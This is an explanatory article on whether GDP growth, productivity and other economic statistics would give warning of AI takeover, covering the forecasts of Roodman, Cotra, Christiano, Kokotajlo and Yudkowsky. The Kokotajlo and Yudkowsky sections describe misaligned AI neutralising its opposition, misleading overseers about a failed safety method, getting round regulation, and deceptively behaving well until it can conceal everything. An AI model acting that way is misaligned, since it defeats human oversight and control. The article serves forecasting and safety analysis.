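# GDP growth and other economic statistics as warning signs of dangerous AI

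## What the statistics measure and why AI forecasters use them

Statistical offices measure the size and make-up of an economy with a few figures called economic aggregates, which include total output, output per hour of work, and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. Governments use them to track recessions and living standards. Some people who forecast the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) use them too. They treat a sharp rise in economic growth as the mark of an AI transformation, and some of them take ordinary growth as a sign that none is close. Other forecasters object that an AI system could become dangerous while all of these figures still looked normal. The two groups disagree about whether people would see signs of a dangerous AI in the figures in time to act.

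### The aggregates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting. A loaf that a household buys counts, but the flour in it does not count again. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of long-run growth for the funder Open Philanthropy, put GWP at $74 trillion for 2019 in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. Growth in this debate means real growth, the rise in output after taking out inflation. If the money value of output rises 5 percent while prices rise 2 percent, real growth is about 3 percent.

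Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a workshop that makes 100 chairs in 50 hours has a labour productivity of two chairs an hour. The labour share is the fraction of income paid for work, and the capital share is the fraction paid to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital. If an economy has an income of $100 and $60 goes to wages and salaries, the labour share is 60 percent and the capital share is 40 percent.

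Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains. Economists calculate it as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × growth of capital) − (labour share × growth of labour)

Suppose output and capital both grow 3 percent in a year, and hours worked grow 1 percent. With the shares above, capital accounts for 1.2 points of the growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves TFP growth of 1.2 percent. A firm that buys more machines for the same staff can raise its labour productivity without raising its TFP.

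According to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics literature, full automation of production would sharply raise the growth rate and lower the labour share, because machines could build more machines without being limited by the supply of workers. Either change would break long-standing growth patterns in the richest economies.

### Growth rates as doubling times

Forecasters often convert growth rates into doubling times. At a steady annual rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

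| Annual growth | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3.5 percent | about 20 years |
| 9.05 percent | 8 years |
| 18.9 percent | 4 years |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years |
| 100 percent | 1 year |

The growth rate in the top row is close to the world's recent rate. An economy growing at that rate for ten years becomes about 41 percent larger, while one growing at 30 percent a year becomes nearly fourteen times its original size.

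Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defined "explosive growth" as GWP growth of more than 30 percent in a year. A later review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), tightened the definition by requiring real GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This rules out a rebound from a disaster, because an economy that loses 40 percent of its output and then recovers it grows by 67 percent during the recovery but ends up no richer than before. The review also specifies that output is what statistical agencies would measure under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies.

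### The date a warning must precede

A leading indicator moves before the event it is used to detect, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Building permits lead construction because builders take them out before they build. Unemployment tends to lag recessions because firms often keep their staff until a slump is well under way. The same statistic can lead one event and lag another. Economic growth might rise only years after developers had built powerful AI but still well before any disaster, which would make it useful as a warning.

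The disaster in question is a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. The usual worry is misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. A warning that came just before a takeover could be too late to help. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo therefore uses an earlier date, the point of no return, which is the day people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. He thinks this would probably come well before any visible catastrophe. It might be the day a company deploys a dangerous system or the day the system's training ends, or it might come years earlier, if weaker AI systems have already sent matters off course. He adds that people would more likely lose their influence over an extended period than on a single day.

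A useful warning has to come far enough before that date for people to respond. Kokotajlo worries that growth may not rise noticeably until afterwards. In discussion of the essay, he put "noticeably" at world growth of about 9 percent a year or more. That is a growth acceleration, meaning growth clearly above its historical range, but it is far short of explosive growth.

One drawback of forecasting the point of no return is that no agency could record it, and people might recognise it only in hindsight, if at all. GDP growth, by contrast, has an official figure that anyone can look up, which probably explains much of its appeal to forecasters.

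### How growth became a marker for AI

Long-run history gave forecasters one reason to look at growth. Over the last twelve thousand years the world economy has, on average, grown faster the larger it became. Roodman worked with estimates of GWP that begin in 10,000 BCE, at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each), and fitted a curve on which the growth rate rises with the level of output. In symbols, with *Y* for output,

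(d*Y*/d*t*) / *Y* = *aY*^*B*, where *B* > 0.

If *B* were zero, the growth rate would be constant and output would double at regular intervals. When *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The solution is *Y* ∝ (*T* − *t*)^(−1/*B*), which goes to infinity at the date *T*, the model's singularity. On Roodman's fitted curve, output multiplies about sixtyfold whenever the time left before the singularity shrinks to a tenth of what it was. For example, output rises from $500 trillion ten years before the singularity to $30.7 quadrillion one year before.

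Plagues, wars and depressions make actual growth less smooth than this, so Roodman added random shocks to the equation and estimated it again. The median predicted date for the singularity was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

Conventional growth theory can produce the same behaviour. In Roodman's worked example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used twice as effectively, yield four times the output. This allows four times the reinvestment, so each stock grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. The standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this acceleration only because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever a society spends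 on research.

Roodman takes the singularity as a sign that the equation stops being accurate at some point, since innovations take time to spread and natural resources run down, and he does not expect infinite output. He also reports that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. An earlier extrapolation gives reason for caution. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, evidently as a joke, projected that world population would reach infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth has halved since its peak in 1968. Roodman concludes that if the long pattern continues, some kind of economic explosion will happen again, most likely through AI. His later paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), again reaches a median of 2047. He contrasts this with what he calls a reasonable view based on present conditions,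 in which growth settles at 2.5 percent a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up.

Nothing in Roodman's equation refers to AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, connected the two by defining transformative AI in terms of economic growth. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described it as software with as much impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and she made that measurable by requiring growth to become ten times faster. Her baseline was an economy that doubles about every 25 years, so the economy would have to double every two and a half years. That is growth of about 32 percent a year, slightly above Davidson's threshold.

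The tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, a condition that Kokotajlo quotes. A system could therefore meet the definition while measured growth stayed at 3 percent, because regulators had not approved it or firms had not yet reorganised around it. The definition deliberately sets aside this deployment lag, the time between a capability existing and people using it widely enough to change output. Repeating the definition without its condition turns a claim about what the technology could do into a prediction about near-term GDP.

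Once they had a growth threshold, forecasters could use a growth curve to estimate a date for AI. Kokotajlo calculated that Roodman's date of 2047 implies a median of 2037 for transformative AI, but reported the figure in order to argue against relying on it. On the fitted curve, growth in 2037 is roughly 20 percent a year. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, found that the model gives a 50 percent probability of growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

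Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used growth for a different purpose in 2018, to describe how abruptly AI would go from modest to overwhelming influence. Writers on AI call this transition takeoff. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had classified takeoffs as slow if they took decades or centuries, moderate if they took months or years, and fast if they took minutes to days. Christiano instead proposed a definition based on the order in which economic doublings occur, according to a note by Kokotajlo for the research group AI Impacts. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling.

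A slow takeoff must include four years in which output grows by an average of 18.9 percent a year before any year of 100 percent growth begins. A world that went from ordinary growth to annual doublings within a decade could easily qualify, though Bostrom would have called the same takeoff moderate. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a single year without ever having doubled over four years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI systems would already have transformed the economy.

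In his note, Kokotajlo also checked how unusual a fast takeoff would be by searching estimates of past GWP for any doubling in *n* years that did not follow an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found two apparent cases. Between 4,000 and 3,000 BCE, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. The other case, less certain because the records are so sparse, falls between 10,000 and 4,000 BCE, around the beginnings of agriculture. By this test the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. The few precedents for a fast one are very old and rest on the least reliable figures in the series.

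In his 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether advances in information technology and AI would carry the economy across "some boundary, after which economic growth will rise rapidly". He proposed six signs to look for, including faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. He concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which lists the six signs in *Tracking the economic singularity*, has since built a monthly tracker on three of them.

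These markers differ in how easily an observer could track them. Cotra's depends on whether software would speed growth tenfold if everyone used it, which published statistics don't measure. Published figures could confirm Christiano's slow takeoff, but only after a four-year doubling was complete, when the economy would already look very strange. Nordhaus's tests are the easiest to follow month by month. Cotra, Christiano and Nordhaus all left human control of AI out of their markers, so anyone who wants to use growth as a warning of takeover needs a separate argument that faster growth would come first.

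Forecasters hold three main views on whether GDP growth would be a warning sign of dangerous AI. Some think a takeover, or at least the point of no return, could well arrive while growth still looked ordinary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, goes further in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) and expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. Others, including Christiano, think AI systems too weak to take over would first push growth far above its historical range, so AI would already have visibly changed the economy by the time people faced the dangerous systems. Still others infer from today's ordinary growth that dangerous AI must be a long way off, because a technology about to transform the economy would already have begun to speed up growth.

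## The case that takeover would come before growth accelerates

Kokotajlo argued at length in December 2020 that the point of no return had a good chance of coming before world output started to grow noticeably faster than usual, possibly several years before.

### Two effects of AI progress

Kokotajlo thinks faster growth would be a result of AI progress, and he doubts that anything else could accelerate the world economy within the next twenty years or so. Space mining, fusion power and 3D printing might do it in principle, but he thinks that unlikely, and robots would need better AI first. So growth would rise some time after developers had built the AI that raised it. He compares predicting AI from GDP trends to predicting fossil fuel use from global temperature trends.

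An AI-caused point of no return would also follow from AI progress. Each event therefore has a date made up of two parts:

date growth accelerates = date AI gains the abilities that raise growth + time those abilities take to raise it

date of the point of no return = date AI gains the abilities that cause it + time those abilities take to cause it

Suppose, for illustration, that in 2030 developers have AI good enough to transform the economy, but firms need six years to install it widely, so growth accelerates in 2036. In 2033 a more capable, misaligned system appears, and it needs one year to put itself beyond human correction. The point of no return then falls in 2034, two years before growth accelerates, even though the economically useful AI came three years before the dangerous one.

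Nothing in the two sums requires the dates to be close. Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to coincide, who would have to show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the two delays are similar. He adds that uncertainty favors his view. It does support his more modest claim that growth is a poor guide to the date of the point of no return, but not the bolder claim that the point of no return comes first, because wide uncertainty about both dates leaves room for either order. He accepts this, writing that growth could accelerate at the same time as the point of no return or years before it, and he calls the scenarios that Christiano and others describe plausible.

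Kokotajlo bases the bolder claim mostly on a difference in speed. To accelerate the world economy, people or AI systems might have to design and test many new products and robots, then build the factories and chip plants to make them. They would also have to compete with established firms that paid their fixed costs long ago and have raised barriers against newcomers. A political or military takeover could skip most of that. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and Kokotajlo suspects that politics can move faster than war, though he grants that many wars last much longer. He also thinks an AI could take over without an overwhelming technological lead, because it could start small and use each gain to make further ones.

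A misaligned AI might not need to seize power openly. According to Kokotajlo, it wins if it neutralises its opposition, because the passage of time then favours it. He described that opposition, as of 2020, as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. If the AI were misaligned because its developers used a faulty safety method, it would only have to persuade the people in charge that the method had worked, and many respected people would presumably be telling them so already. He also doesn't expect rivalry between several misaligned AIs to protect anyone, because European empires conquered other peoples while fighting one another.

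Much of the argument depends on this step, which depends on how strong the opposition is. A government that employed its own inspectors and was willing to shut systems down would take longer to neutralise than a few bloggers.

### The scenarios

Kokotajlo lists eight kinds of scenario in which the point of no return comes first, including the quiet neutralising of opposition, and leaves a ninth entry for whatever he has missed. They differ in why growth hasn't risen yet. In some of them, nobody has yet built AI that could raise it:

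- The skills needed to succeed in politics or war turn out to be easier to develop than the skills needed to speed up a whole economy.
- The first very capable AI costs too much to replace ordinary workers. A political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant adviser, but no firm would pay that for a clerk.
- People who dismiss AI risk control a major company or government project and use weaker AI systems to win the argument about it.
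- AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that solving the safety and governance problems becomes vastly harder.
- Causing an existential catastrophe proves easier or quicker than accelerating growth. Kokotajlo remarks that dozens of actors could already cause one, while none could accelerate world growth. An AI might do it on purpose, and people might do it on purpose or by accident.

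In the others, AI that could raise growth exists but hasn't spread far enough to do so:

- Building the new products and factories takes years, and a takeover takes less.
- Rival great powers keep most of the best AI research to themselves, as in a cold war, so the technology never reaches the market.
- AI tools speed up research so much that, by the time the first of them have pushed world growth past 3 percent a year, developers have already built several better generations, at least one of which is dangerous. Kokotajlo calls this a "sonic boom".
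- Regulation keeps AI out of the economy until some system is powerful enough to get round the rules. Kokotajlo added this possibility later and credited it to Yudkowsky.
- All the important skills arrive close together, so AI passes quickly from doing everything badly and expensively to doing everything well and cheaply. Growth then accelerates shortly after the point of no return.

Kokotajlo argues that the length of the list matters because any one of these scenarios would be enough. An objector could reply that there are many more ways to be economically useful than ways to take over, so some extra growth ought to appear before the first point of no return. Kokotajlo answers with a rough model in which AI has to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, say 30 percent, before growth accelerates. By then, he suggests, it may also have automated the tasks that a takeover requires.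 This answer fails if those tasks are among the last that AI masters, and he offers no evidence that they aren't, saying only that his assumption "doesn't seem crazy".

The list also includes disasters other than AI takeover. A person who released an engineered disease could end civilisation without any AI gaining control. Growth figures would give no warning of such a disaster, but that would also be true in a world without advanced AI.

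He also describes a dilemma for anyone who relies on growth as a warning sign. If the strategically important skills arrive together, takeoff is probably fast and growth accelerates too late to be useful. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones. Only the first case favours a point of no return before growth accelerates.

Two longer stories in the essay show how AI could become dangerous before growth accelerates. Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return: small failures that people can learn from, variety among AI systems, widespread alarm about the risk, many competing developers, and a world that has become strange in general. All of these hold in his first story. Weaker AI systems are extremely profitable and everyone is worried, but new technology takes several years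 to spread widely enough to affect world output. During those years, a deceptive human-level AI neutralises its opposition. Soon afterwards, AI research speeds up so sharply that growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no period of 30 percent growth in between. Christiano's growth test would classify this takeoff as fast, although people had plenty of warning from sources other than GDP.

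In the second story, a government and a leading technology company pool the country's large computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At that price a 2,000-hour working year would cost $20 million, so the AI barely changes the economy. It is still clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return soon passes. High costs, scarce computing power and the remaining restrictions on the AI then slow progress, and world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow when measured by growth, but anyone who treated the first boom year as the start of a warning period would be too late.

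### The European precedent

Kokotajlo cited the European empires as a real case of conquest preceding growth. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet on Roodman's estimates, world output in 1700 seemed to be on the same trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760, and world growth picked up markedly only around 1850. Kokotajlo argues that nobody in the year 1000 could have told whose culture would dominate the world, but that by 1700 it was fairly clear and people outside the West could do little to change it.

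Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On Kokotajlo's reading of history, such a takeoff would bring upheavals comparable to the colonial conquests before growth noticeably accelerated.

One critic objected in an online reply to the essay that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The critic compared population figures for Britain and Spain from the Maddison Project, a database of historical economic estimates, with the usual, less certain figures for the world. Population is a reasonable stand-in for output in this period because living standards changed slowly.

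| Population growth, percent a year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Spain | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| World | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

A population growing at 0.14 percent a year doubles in 500 years. Had the world grown at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, its population would have multiplied about 4,000 times, whereas standard estimates put the increase nearer to fiftyfold. By that measure, Britain was already growing unusually fast before 1500, and it grew nearly three times as fast while Europeans were conquering the Americas.

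Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would accelerate there first. But he thought an observer would still have struggled to recognise the acceleration in time. In the series he used, world output grew about 0.40 percent a year in the late seventeenth century, but it had reached 0.47 percent during a spurt in the fourteenth. An observer could have attributed the later rise to recovery and noise until the figures for 1700 came in, by which time the point of no return had passed.

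The critic then converted the story to modern speeds. US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. A cautious observer announces a new era only at the end of the seven-year doubling, though life has clearly become strange before then. The critic would not have found this surprising and wasn't sure that the two disagreed about much. Kokotajlo conceded that the historical case was weaker evidence than he had thought for a wide gap between growth and the point of no return.

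In the converted story, US growth averages about 4.7 percent a year for 15 years and then about 10.4 percent for seven. Anyone following the leading economy would have seen many years of unusual figures before the end, even if economists explained them away for a while. So the precedent shows that a worldwide total can hide an acceleration in one country, and that people can misread an acceleration they do see. It gives little support to the claim that a takeover would come during ordinary growth. Kokotajlo had warned against relying heavily on historical analogies. In a later review posted beneath the LessWrong version of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he added that Christiano also objected to the precedent and that he took the objection seriously.

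### Yudkowsky's version

Kokotajlo treats an early point of no return as likely but uncertain. Yudkowsky was much more confident in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. He wrote that he mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He was willing to argue that world output would not double over any four-year period before the world ended. If an AI then consumed the solar system in a few days, that could technically count as the first one-year doubling, which would make takeoff fast by Christiano's definition.

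Yudkowsky's argument rests partly on his view that governments and the slow adoption of new methods limit growth more than a shortage of inventions does. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that approval takes up nearly all the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Rich countries could raise world output a great deal by opening their borders and building more houses, but they choose not to, and the laws that restrict building would also restrict an AI that could build houses. He concludes that AI can transform GDP only once it is capable enough to get around governments, and he believes that an AI that capable could also kill everyone. He imagined a company's technology ending the world a few years before regulators were on course to approve its self-driving car.

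Yudkowsky also expects small improvements in AI to have sudden effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of fission releases neutrons that set off the next. The reaction dies out if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, and keeps growing if it is 1.001 times. He thinks AI that improves itself could have a similar threshold. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which by his estimate have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech" but less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. An AI just below the threshold might therefore have little effect on output or anything else that people track.

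Deception could make a takeover even harder to see coming. A system that could conceal only 95 percent of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well and wait until it was certain of concealing everything before acting. Its operators would see only good behaviour up to that point.

Observers can test the claim about regulation by watching what happens to new AI products in each country. Christiano doubted the claim, replying that some governments would surely let people build factories, robots and solar panels even if others refused. The claim about thresholds is much harder to test because, on Yudkowsky's account, everything looks normal until a system crosses one.

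Yudkowsky allowed that growth might accelerate first. He imagined a fairly crude AI that flooded social media with arguments for open borders and house building, won over voters in several rich countries, and so doubled world output in four years. He thought everyone would still die afterwards. A growth boom would count against his forecast of the order of events, but he wouldn't take it as a sign of safety.

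### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men found it hard to turn this disagreement into a bet, partly because both tended to forecast the next few years by extending current trends. They settled on large GDP gains as an early sign favouring Christiano, and early AI success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary school students, as one favouring Yudkowsky, who was readier to expect sudden jumps in ability.

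Growth data could prove Christiano right long before any disaster, but Yudkowsky only when disaster was near. Christiano tried to get around this problem with a bet he described in a comment under his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave a 25 percent chance to four consecutive years of real growth above 10 percent before 2045, provided that both men judged automation to be the cause. Yudkowsky would win if the end looked too close for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew 50 percent in one year after growing less than 10 percent the year before. Four years of 10 percent growth would make the economy about 46 percent larger, which is much less than the doubling in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff.

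The International Mathematical Olympiad could give an earlier answer. Yudkowsky put at least 16 percent on AI having the technical ability to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano at first said under 4 percent, a figure he gave before studying the problems, as he explains on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. After seeing from past contests that solving four of the six problems sometimes earns a gold, he raised his figure in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* to 8 percent for a gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He kept 4 percent for an AI that could solve the hardest problem.

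In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's Olympiad. Both systems solved five of the six problems and missed the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule.

At first it was unclear whether this met the terms. The forecasts took their conditions from an existing challenge to build a gold-winning AI, which also required developers to release the system publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had excluded that requirement from his forecast, and Christiano had said he didn't care about it, but both wanted a system that was built before the contest and kept to its time limits. One reader thought OpenAI's announcement did not yet qualify. The market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged success. A later comment under *IMO challenge bet with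 Eliezer* reports that it did so, with Christiano confirming. This is a reader's report, but it suggests that he accepted the result as a gold under the agreed terms. Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem held up.

Christiano had said in advance how far people should shift toward Yudkowsky's view if he lost. Yudkowsky had given the event a 16 percent chance and Christiano had given it 8 percent, so it was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. On a strict reading, someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question and that people could reasonably shift much less.

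He had also written that an AI gold would raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30 percent to perhaps 50, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to about 40. He expected somewhat smaller increases if the winning system could not solve the hardest problems.

None of this is strong evidence about growth. Christiano had said in the 2021 discussion that a gold medal could come well before massive economic impact, and that only the early date would surprise him. He also pointed out that companies had spent little on automated theorem proving, so a jump there would not refute his expectation of smooth progress in fields that attract heavy investment. Yudkowsky would expect a gold medal to come in a year of ordinary growth, but Christiano's view allows this too. Christiano's forecast was wrong about how soon AI would reach a particular level in mathematics,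 which is largely separate from whether takeover or faster growth comes first.

### Short timelines and the growth test

In a review of his own essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo wrote that he still stood by it. He thought the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerated, and that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios where events happened in that order. He had discussed the essay with Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products could reach the market much faster than earlier inventions had. Kokotajlo found some of Christiano's points helpful but did not change his mind.

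In a comment on the 2021 exchange, Kokotajlo also connected the order of events to when advanced AI arrives. If human-level AI arrives in 2030 and Christiano's slow takeoff is right, he reasoned, world output should double in 2029, having already doubled over the four years from 2025 to 2028. For that to happen, the economy would probably have had to be accelerating already when he wrote, and he saw no sign of it.

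A forecaster has to give up either the early date or the slow takeoff. By Kokotajlo's account, Cotra and Christiano mostly concluded that AI would probably take more than ten years. He mostly kept the early date and concluded that takeoff would be fast on the growth definition, though he said all three of them did some of both. He reported that Christiano had also said takeoff would probably be fast if human-level AI came within ten years.

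The argument is stronger the sooner human-level AI is expected, because a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling of GDP to fit into the time remaining. If human-level AI is three years away and the world economy is still growing at 3 percent a year, there is almost no time left for a slow takeoff. This conclusion depends on the date being right, and Kokotajlo bases the date on estimates of how much computing power advanced AI would need, not on GDP.

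## The case that growth would accelerate first

Kokotajlo's argument about short timelines starts from a date for human-level AI and works out what growth should come before it. Christiano's case for a slow takeoff doesn't depend on a date. He asks what systems developers would have built just before the first dangerous one, and how much those systems would already have changed.

### Slightly worse AI

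A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. Christiano (2018) therefore concluded in *Takeoff speeds* that someone would build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) before anyone built AGI itself. The worse version might cost more to run, for instance, or make more mistakes.

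He then argued that the slightly worse system would already be enormously valuable, bringing almost as much growth and military capability as the better one. He roughly estimated that incredibly powerful AI might make world output grow 100 percent a year and very powerful AI might make it grow 50 percent, and he expected years to pass between the two, rather than months or decades. At 50 percent a year, output would grow to 2.25 times its size in two years, so a two-year gap would meet his growth test for a slow takeoff.

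Christiano chose output because it is a simple consequence of powerful AI and, he thinks, a good indicator of its other consequences, including large military advantages. If he is right, AI would already have transformed the economy and defences by the time a system capable of takeover appeared, and that system's opponents would have AI nearly as good. An AI that could defeat today's armies might well fail against the armies of an economy that had doubled in four years.

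Christiano's conclusion requires AI's most dangerous abilities to improve gradually and output to follow them closely. The second assumption is weaker. If takeover depends mainly on political persuasion, as in some of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI could improve as smoothly as Christiano expects without a noticeable change in growth.

The case also requires firms to put new AI to use quickly. Christiano's point to Kokotajlo about how fast AI products reach the market applies here, since customers can switch to a new AI model over the internet without waiting for a factory. Recent sales give this some support. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). But sales figures don't measure how long customers can take to put AI to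 use after buying it.

Christiano described a slow takeoff as one in which AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later in calendar time, and the effects are early only relative to superintelligence. But if two people agree on when the most powerful systems will arrive, the one who expects a slow takeoff should expect the economy to change before that date.

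### The additive model

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a later online post, contains an objection that grants Christiano gradual progress. AI could improve steadily for years and still make up such a small part of the economy that it hardly affected GDP until it was about to overtake everything else. Christiano replied with a simple model. If AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, the two kinds of output just add up:

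world output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output is 1 this year and grows 3 percent a year, while AI output is also 1 this year and triples every year. Total output is 2 this year and 1.03 + 3 = 4.03 next year, the first time it doubles within a year. Four years ago, human output was 0.89 and AI output was 0.01, for a total of 0.90. Total output therefore slightly more than doubled in the four years before the first one-year doubling began, which makes the takeoff slow on Christiano's test.

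Now suppose that AI output grows tenfold every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, because AI output then rises from 0.125 to 1.25 in a year. Over the four years before that, total output rises from 0.89 to 1.125, a factor of 1.27, so this takeoff is fast.

The two cases also look very different from year to year:

| Year of growth | AI output triples each year | AI output grows tenfold each year |
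|---|---|---|
| Four years before the doubling year | 5.7 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Three years before | 10.7 percent | 3.1 percent |
| Two years before | 23.8 percent | 4.2 percent |
| One year before | 53.4 percent | 14.4 percent |
| The doubling year | 101.5 percent | 102.7 percent |

World growth passes Kokotajlo's 9 percent mark three years before the doubling year in the threefold case, but only one year before in the tenfold case.

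If AI output multiplies by *g* each year and human output stays flat, total output doubles within a year once AI output reaches 1/(*g* − 2) of human output. The faster AI output grows, the smaller it is relative to human output when the one-year doubling begins, and the less it has added to the economy before then. If *g* is 2 or less, the economy never doubles in a single year. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is at about threefold growth a year, or 3.2 if human output grows 3 percent a year. When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought the economic output of general AI was already growing faster than threefold a year.

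### What the model leaves out

Christiano nevertheless expected a slower takeoff than the model implies, mainly because people and AI systems are complements, meaning they can produce more together than separately. If an AI drafts contracts and a lawyer checks them, for example, the lawyer can serve more clients, so output begins to rise while AI is still too weak to do the lawyer's whole job. Christiano thought even modest complementarity would slow takeoff significantly. One form of it arises if AI systems can handle short tasks before long ones and so need people to manage the long ones. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow.

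Another participant in the discussion believed that complementarity was low enough to ignore and cited Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when only part of a job is sped up, the rest limits the total gain. When AI does 90 percent of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the old speed, the job still takes a tenth of the time. Taking the person out removes the limit, so much of the gain might not arrive until full automation. The participant said they would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about complementarity. But Amdahl's law alone doesn't imply a fast takeoff, because an economy in which AI did half of every job could already produce twice as much, provided that people found other useful work for the time they saved. Automation would also have to go from a small share of most jobs to nearly all of them in a short time.

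Christiano also expects scarce capital to hold growth back. AI workers need computers and machinery, which are harder to multiply than software. Doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the results, because research also needs large training runs and some researchers would duplicate one another's work. These limits would delay the first one-year doubling, leaving more time for a four-year doubling to finish before it. He thinks none of them is enough by itself to make takeoff slow.

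Investment could slow as well. Part of AI's rapid growth came from companies increasing their spending quickly, and Christiano expected that to become harder once they were spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, as they now are. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, much of it extending through 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

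Takeoff could also speed up because most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do. If AI systems put half their effort into improving AI, progress could accelerate once their output matched that of millions of people, long before it matched that of billions. At that point, they would have done little for the rest of the economy. High pay in AI research weakens this effect, because a researcher who earns ten or a hundred times a typical wage counts for that much more in output. Christiano expected AI researchers' work to be worth at least ten times typical work, but doubted that AI companies would receive a large fraction of GDP before transformative AI.

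The value of each additional AI system could also rise. Extra copies of an AI add little to the economy today, but Christiano expects them eventually to add at least as much as extra workers would. AI output would then grow faster than the supply of AI. Investors who saw this might spend more, which would speed up growth just before the first one-year doubling.

The answer could therefore depend on how statisticians value AI research. Christiano thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some plausible measures of output and slow by others. He imagined alien accountants who valued everything on Earth by its future benefits, including research that had not yet earned any money, and he considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by their measure. GDP statisticians cannot foresee those benefits and value research mostly at what it costs.

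In 2018 Christiano gave a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff on the growth definition. His estimate was about a third around the time of his debate with Yudkowsky, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In his reply to the post he raised it to 40 to 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was for worlds where AI output grew slightly too fast for a four-year doubling to finish in time. His probability for much more abrupt scenarios, in which AI seems to gain great power almost instantly, had fallen below 10 percent.

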